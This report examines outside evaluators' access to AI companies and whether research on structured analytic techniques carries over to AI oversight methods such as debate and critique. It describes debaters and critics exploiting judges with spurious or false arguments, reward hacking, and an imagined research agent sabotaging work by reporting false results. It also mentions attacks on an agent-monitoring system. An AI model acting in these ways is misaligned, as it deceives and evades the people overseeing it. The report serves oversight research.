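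On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access", which for six people includes company equipment, workspace and internal tools. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto publication of their conclusions. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) adds that Anthropic can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

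| METR's work | Anthropic's rights over the text | How Anthropic used them |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot report, October 2025 | Review before publication, under a non-disclosure agreement | Made no changes |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | Review and edit | METR approved the final text |
| Misalignment section, October 2026 | Veto and redact | Redacted nothing; METR made minor changes after feedback |
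| Acceleration assessment, November 2026 | Redact non-public information | Redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative |

Although Anthropic could have blocked the review, it redacted nothing from it. It redacted a great deal from the assessment for which METR had far more access. A reviewer who sees more confidential information has more to leave out, so a company's formal rights are a poor guide to how much the public will learn. In November, METR could at least disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them.

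*Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes OpenAI's agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each assessor works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. Assessors can refuse a delay, but they may find it hard to do so if they want to keep their access.

### Errors found and errors missed

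These reviews show that outsiders can find mistakes in a company's reasoning and get some of them corrected. They do not show what share of the mistakes the outsiders found, so a short list of problems may mean that a report is sound or that the reviewers missed a lot.

There are ways to estimate the number missed. If two teams review the same report separately, the overlap between their lists gives a rough total:

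estimated total errors = (errors found by team A × errors found by team B) ÷ errors found by both

If one team finds 20 errors, the other finds 15, and 10 are on both lists, the estimated total is 30. The teams have found 25 different errors between them, so about five remain. This method works only if the teams are independent and every error is about equally easy to find. If both teams find the obvious errors and miss the subtle ones, the estimate will be too low. The method would not have worked for the pilot, because METR had a draft of the internal team's review.

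A company could also plant known errors in a draft and count how many the reviewers find, as developers do when they train critic models. Anthropic and METR did not do this in the pilot.

Reviewers can more easily show that a flaw is real in a working system than in an argument, because an attack on a system either works or doesn't, while a disagreement about an argument may come down to judgement. METR's *Updates* records that one employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. But even a successful attack is weak evidence of how many other vulnerabilities remain.

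The reviewers' agreement that risks were low is also weak evidence that the process works. METR agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion about the pilot, the February report and the August models. If the models were too limited to cause a catastrophe, a lenient reviewer and a strict one would both have agreed. The process would face a harder test if the reviewers thought a model was dangerous and the company wanted to release it.

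### Secrecy and independence

Anthropic says it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. It said the November redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for the company's safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

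This reason has some merit, because if rapid acceleration is a risk, publishing a guide to it could make matters worse. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead over its competitors, and readers cannot tell which purpose a particular redaction serves. METR had judged the pilot's redactions justified, but in November it reported Anthropic's reason without endorsing it.

Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but accepted them as a tradeoff for getting the assessment. He supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic. A subpoena might let legislators see the evidence without the company having to give it to competitors.

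Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic and has only authority that the company can revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that accountants with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but those supervisors have government authority.

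Gyges wrote a month before Anthropic announced the new terms, which answer part of the objection by removing the veto. METR also showed that it is willing to embarrass the company when it criticised the February report. But reviewers' access still depends on the organisation under review, as it does for intelligence red cells.

According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Hugging Face has an interest in the matter because it was in early talks with Anthropic about becoming an evaluator. But a repeatable test would address the main weakness of the November assessment. Anthropic could give a second team the same private data and have it reach its own estimate before seeing METR's. The public still would not see the evidence but would learn whether two groups of experts interpreted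 it the same way.

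## Which findings carry over to AI oversight

Nobody appears to have compared the tests of structured analytic techniques directly with those of AI oversight protocols, though a few authors have drawn on intelligence analysis in work on AI. Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026), in *Signals in the Noise*, use open-source intelligence methods to detect AI systems that operate outside human control. *Analytic Abduction* (2026) presents its method for coordinating people and AI systems as an extension of Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), with a formal rule for when to commit to a hypothesis. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *from benchmark to threat model using capability trajectories*, recommends structured techniques for questioning the assumption that oversight will have time to adapt to dangerous AI.

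Irving and Askell (2019) come closest to applying research on structured analytic techniques to AI oversight. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, they take the Good Judgment Project, which a US intelligence agency funded, as a model for debate research. They hope that researchers can find, train or assemble "superjudges", as the project did with superforecasters. But they draw on forecasting research, not on ACH or devil's advocacy.

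The table compares the cases on five points that affect whether a result from one applies to another.

| Case | Whose error it should correct | Who selects the evidence | Does the challenger believe the challenge? | What researchers measured | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACH | The analyst's own | Researchers, in most experiments | No challenger | Accuracy, coherence, bias | Usual methods or simple prompts |
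| Devil's advocacy | The group's | The group and the advocate | Not necessarily | Mostly rated quality or range of ideas | No critic, or a real dissenter |
| Red cells | The agency's | The unit, from what it can see | Sometimes | Nothing systematic | None |
| Forecasting training | The forecaster's own | The forecaster | No assigned challenger | Accuracy | No training |
| Debate | The AI system's | Mostly the debaters | Not necessarily; training rewards winning | Judges' accuracy | Consultancy or unaided judges |
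| Critique | The AI system's | The critic and the judge | Depends on its instructions | Flaws found, accuracy | Unaided people, sometimes deference |
| Outside review | The company's | The company controls access | Usually | Errors found | None |

In debate, the systems whose claims the judge has to check also select the evidence. In most ACH experiments, by contrast, the researchers supplied the evidence and had no interest in misleading anyone.

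### Why the findings might carry over

Many oversight protocols depend on a human judge, or on a model that imitates one, and people are no less prone to confirmation bias when a machine supplies the arguments. Irving and Askell think of debate as an amplifier. It could help a judge who is willing to drop a bias once someone points it out to reach better conclusions than they would alone. But it could make a judge more biased if they welcome any argument for what they already believe, because the debaters would learn to supply such arguments. Irving and Askell therefore suspect that debate works above some threshold of judging ability and fails below it, though they call this only an intuition.

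The results so far do not show which side of the threshold people are on. Debate made human judges more accurate in both of the newest trials, but the judges still made many mistakes.

AI judges can show something like the human bias. Carro and colleagues told some judge models to hold a false general belief about the subject of a debate. Claude Sonnet 4 then chose the right answer 13% of the time before the debate and 8% afterwards. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the same kind of instruction, improved from 4% to 20%. An instruction to believe something only approximates a real belief, but the results suggest that debate can reinforce one judge's mistakes while correcting some of another's.

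A second argument for transfer comes from history. Agencies adopted structured techniques because they seemed likely to work, and the best known of them then did poorly in experiments. Marchio (2023), in *Instituting Devil's Advocacy in IC Analysis after the Arab-Israeli War*, writes that lessons from the failed scheme of the 1970s encouraged later challenge units and wider use of structured techniques, although the agencies still had little evidence that these improved judgements. AI companies are at an earlier stage. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using a scalable oversight protocol in production, so researchers may still be able to test the protocols before companies depend on them. The history is a good reason to run those tests, but it doesn't reliably predict their results, because probability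 training and averaging also seemed likely to work and both improved forecasts.

People also skip steps. Only 5 of the 25 British analysts who learned ACH followed its central rule. In debate, software can partly solve this problem by making each AI system reply, limiting the length of its arguments and checking its quotations, but it can't make the judge read carefully. The finding therefore applies to any step that a person must carry out, and matters less for protocols that require little human work.

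The best-supported parallel is that people can handle evidence better without reaching better conclusions. ACH helped analysts see which evidence was useful but did not make their answers more accurate, and assigning roles led groups to share more facts without improving their decisions. Similarly, AI critics help people find more flaws, but the final verdicts often improve little or not at all. Counting the flaws people find therefore can't replace measuring the accuracy of their verdicts.

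### Why they might not

Developers can train AI systems to debate by running thousands of debates and rewarding the winners, whereas a manager might ask a colleague to play devil's advocate a few times a year. According to *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), the theory of debate guarantees accurate supervision only once training has converged, roughly the point at which neither debater can do better by changing its strategy. The newest trials with human judges used debaters that had not been trained this way, so they are only indirect evidence about how debate would work after such training.

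Training could also make debate less reliable. Irving and Askell warn that an experiment with unpractised debaters might find that honesty wins only because nobody has yet learned to lie well. Experiments that trained debaters against AI judges have had mixed results:

- The debate training that Kenton and colleagues ran reduced reward hacking. A weaker judge was easier to exploit, but adding a round of debate made up for this.
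- A similar experiment by Wells and others, which Kenton and colleagues summarise, made answers more accurate, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections.

Kenton and colleagues think critics will probably learn to exploit the judge unless researchers restrict the debaters. Because critics can be trained, the poor results of human devil's advocates are not enough reason to dismiss debate, but this doesn't show that training favours the truth. There may also be a limit to how strong a system any protocol can oversee. Elasky and colleagues cite an experiment with four oversight games in which debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in skill, but success in every game fell as the overseen system grew stronger.

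Another difference is that oversight researchers can score their protocols cheaply by asking AI judges thousands of questions with known answers. Carro and colleagues analysed more than 75,000 decisions by AI judges, compared with 507 by people. Regular scoring helped the forecasting tournament's researchers drop methods that did not work, and it could help oversight researchers do the same.

Easy scoring is less useful if AI judges behave differently from people, as they did in Carro and colleagues' trial. In the COVID-19 trial, Rahman and colleagues had models imitate people with particular backgrounds and beliefs, and these models were right 78.5% of the time after debate, compared with 70.1% for human judges. A test with AI judges could therefore overstate how well people would do. The tests also need known answers, so they can only use questions that somebody can already answer.

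The most basic difference between ACH and debate is that analysts using ACH have to correct their own reasoning, while a debate judge only has to recognise a flaw that someone else points out. The UK AI Security Institute describes scalable oversight as reducing harder problems to easier ones on which people's judgement is reliable. The judge's easier task may help explain why debate has had more encouraging results than ACH.

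But a judge's own mistakes can decide a debate. Irving and Askell describe an informal debate between two experts about whether two classes of computational problem are probably equal. The lay judge picked the liar because of a misunderstanding about the question, which the honest debater didn't know to correct. In a later debate on another question, a judge could interrupt throughout, and everyone who judged it identified the honest debater. Trained debaters might exploit such misunderstandings. Voudouris (2026) argues in *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?* that they can steer a debate towards the judge's blind spots.

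### Advocate or authentic dissenter

When researchers assign each AI debater an answer to defend, its role is much like a devil's advocate's. Training also rewards the debater for winning, which encourages it to search harder for the best argument than an unmotivated person in the same role might, but doesn't discourage it from using false arguments that help it win. This makes it less like an authentic dissenter and perhaps most like a lawyer who is paid only for winning.

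If a critic has to object to everything, as a devil's advocate does, the fact that it objects is not evidence of a flaw. Letting the critic agree is therefore a step towards authentic dissent, but its reward matters too. Kenton and colleagues told one version of their critic to confirm correct solutions and criticise only important flaws, and another to present the strongest evidence against the solution. Both versions got a higher reward when the judge rejected the solution, so even the one told to be fair had an incentive to object. The estimator in prover-estimator debate has incentives more like an authentic dissenter's, because it can lose by being too doubtful as well as by being too trusting.

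The advantage of authentic dissent may matter less in debate than it did in Nemeth's experiments. Her participants were members of a group, and she measured the thoughts and solutions they produced, not the accuracy of an outsider's verdict. In a debate with assigned answers, both sides are equally insincere. A judge who discounts insincere arguments can discount both and still tell which is stronger, and debate has helped judges under these conditions. A lone AI critic has no opponent whose arguments would be discounted equally, so the finding that senior group members gave little weight to objections they thought an AI had written is more of a concern for critique than for debate.

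### What a safety argument must assume about judges

A company might one day cite debate training as evidence that its system is safe, and the quality of the judges would then become part of the argument. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, work out what such an argument would need. They imagine an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by reporting false results. Their argument has four parts:

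1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game well.
2. Playing the game well means giving correct answers in all but a small fraction of cases.
3. Continued training during use keeps the error rate low.
4. The company restricts the agent so that a few bad actions cannot do unacceptable harm.

The second part depends on the judges. They can make some random errors, because these should average out over many rounds of training. Systematic errors do not average out, so the company has to show that they stay below some limit. If a model replaces human judges, the company also has to show that the model's judgments do not differ systematically from theirs.

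A judge's average accuracy does not reveal which kind of error they make. Suppose one judge is right 80% of the time on every kind of question. Another is right 95% of the time on most questions, but only 20% of the time on the fifth of them that involve statistics:

0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 20% = 80%

The two judges are equally accurate overall, but a system trained with the first does best by telling the truth about everything, while a system trained with the second does best by lying about statistics.

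Confirmation bias is a systematic error, so research on it bears directly on this assumption. Buhl and colleagues suggest testing judges in trial debates on questions with known answers. They acknowledge that the results may not extend to questions whose answers nobody can check, that judges may have unknown biases, and that it is hard to say how much error is acceptable. They expect good human judgement to be one of the hardest parts of the argument, and do not think anyone can yet make a strong case of this kind.

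Using several judges, like averaging forecasts, helps with random errors but not with shared ones. If three judges make independent errors and each is right 60% of the time, a majority vote is right 65% of the time, but if each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 35% of the time. Voudouris therefore recommends juries only where jurors' errors are relatively uncorrelated.

The mix of judges mattered in Carro and colleagues' AI panels. In panels of seven copies of one model, outnumbered judges who were right gave up the right answer during discussion 17% of the time, while outnumbered judges who were wrong adopted it only 9% of the time. In panels that mixed different models and personas, outnumbered judges gave up the right answer 11% of the time and adopted it 28% of the time. This resembles the finding that human groups do better when their members really disagree.

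### What to compare a protocol with

Recchia and colleagues argue that researchers should check whether a protocol beats simply deferring to the AI. In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) explain that this check is not enough, because a judge who believes everything the AI says rewards lies as much as the truth. Such a judge will be very accurate as long as the AI is honest. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, chose the correct answer to more than 90% of a sample of school mathematics problems. But the judge offers no protection if the AI becomes dishonest.

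They also consider a consultant who is wrong half the time too weak a baseline. They propose running a protocol twice on each question, once with the AI arguing for the true answer and once for the false one, and comparing how far the judge believes it:

agent score difference = log(belief in the AI when it argues for the truth) − log(belief in the AI when it argues for the falsehood)

If the judge gives the AI's answer a probability of 0.8 when it is true and 0.6 when it is false, the difference between the natural logs of the two probabilities is about 0.29. A judge who always defers to the AI gives a probability of 1 in both cases, so the difference is 0.

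Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tested this on 100 mathematics problems with GPT-4o mini as the judge, using a version of the measure with a maximum of 2. Debate scored about 1.4, far above consultancy at about 0.3 but only a little above the judge's unaided opinion at 1.2. The models were lying on instruction, and a system that had learned to deceive might lie better.

The relevant comparison depends on the decision. Someone accepting or rejecting an AI's answers today needs to know whether a protocol works better than deferring to the AI. A developer choosing what to reward in training needs to know how strongly the protocol favors true answers over false ones. Researchers can help both by recording how often judges accept right answers and how often they accept wrong ones.

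### A more informative trial

Artner and colleagues called for controlled experiments on structured techniques under realistic conditions, and Irving and Askell called for similar experiments on debate. A good trial of debate could randomly assign people to three groups, with the same questions, the same time and the same access to evidence:

- One group answers unaided.
- One group sees the AI's answer and nothing else.
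- One group sees the AI's answer and a debate about it.

Full deference can be scored without participants, because it is exactly as accurate as the AI. The second group shows how much people actually defer when they have only the answer. A fourth group could read a case for each answer without rebuttals, which would show whether the exchange between debaters helps.

Irving and Askell's criteria are a good guide to choosing questions. The researchers, but not the judges, should know the answers. The false answers should be plausible, and the debaters should know more than the judges. The judges should be able to check some facts, but the full argument should be too long to fit in the debate. The AI's mistakes should be ones it makes by itself, at its usual rate, and participants should know roughly what that rate is. The debaters should train against similar judges beforehand. Otherwise debate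 might look good only because the dishonest side was unskilled.

Researchers can check whether judges follow the steps by using software to record which arguments each judge opened and for how long. They can also ask judges to state the best objection to the answer they chose. The main analysis should still include everyone in each group, including those who skipped steps, because a protocol that people tend to skip will work less well in practice.

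The number of people depends on how small an improvement the trial needs to detect. Suppose the AI is right 90% of the time, and people who see the debate catch half of its wrong answers and reject one in thirty of its right ones. They turn 5% of all answers from wrong to right and 3% from right to wrong, so they score 92%, two points better than deference. For an 80% chance of detecting this gain at the usual 5% significance level, the debate group needs:

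number of judgements = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 + 0.03 − 0.02²) ÷ 0.02² ≈ 1,560

The figures 1.96 and 0.84 are the standard values for that significance level and that chance of detection. The middle term is the variance of the gain or loss on a single answer. If each person judges ten answers, this comes to 156 people. Some people are more careful than others, so one person's judgements are not independent. If the correlation between them is 0.05, the required number of judgements rises by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.05 = 1.45, to about 2,260. That is roughly 230 people in the debate group, or 690 in total across three groups of equal size.

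Earlier trials were smaller. Recchia and colleagues' first experiment produced 768 judgements, and Carro and colleagues' trial produced 507. Carro and colleagues had calculated that they needed at least 200 people to detect a medium-sized effect, which is a gap of about 25 percentage points between two groups that are right about half the time. No protocol can improve that much on an AI that is already right 90% of the time.

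Even 690 people is a minimum, because judgements of the same question also tend to be right or wrong together, so the trial would need many questions as well as many people. If four people in each group judged each question, the trial would use about 575 questions, and the AI would get fewer than 60 of them wrong. That is a small sample for learning which kinds of false answer regularly fool people, which is the most important thing to know when making a safety argument based on debate. The researchers could therefore take the wrong answers that most judges accepted, write new questions of the same kind, and test whether wrong answers to those questions fool a new group of judges too.
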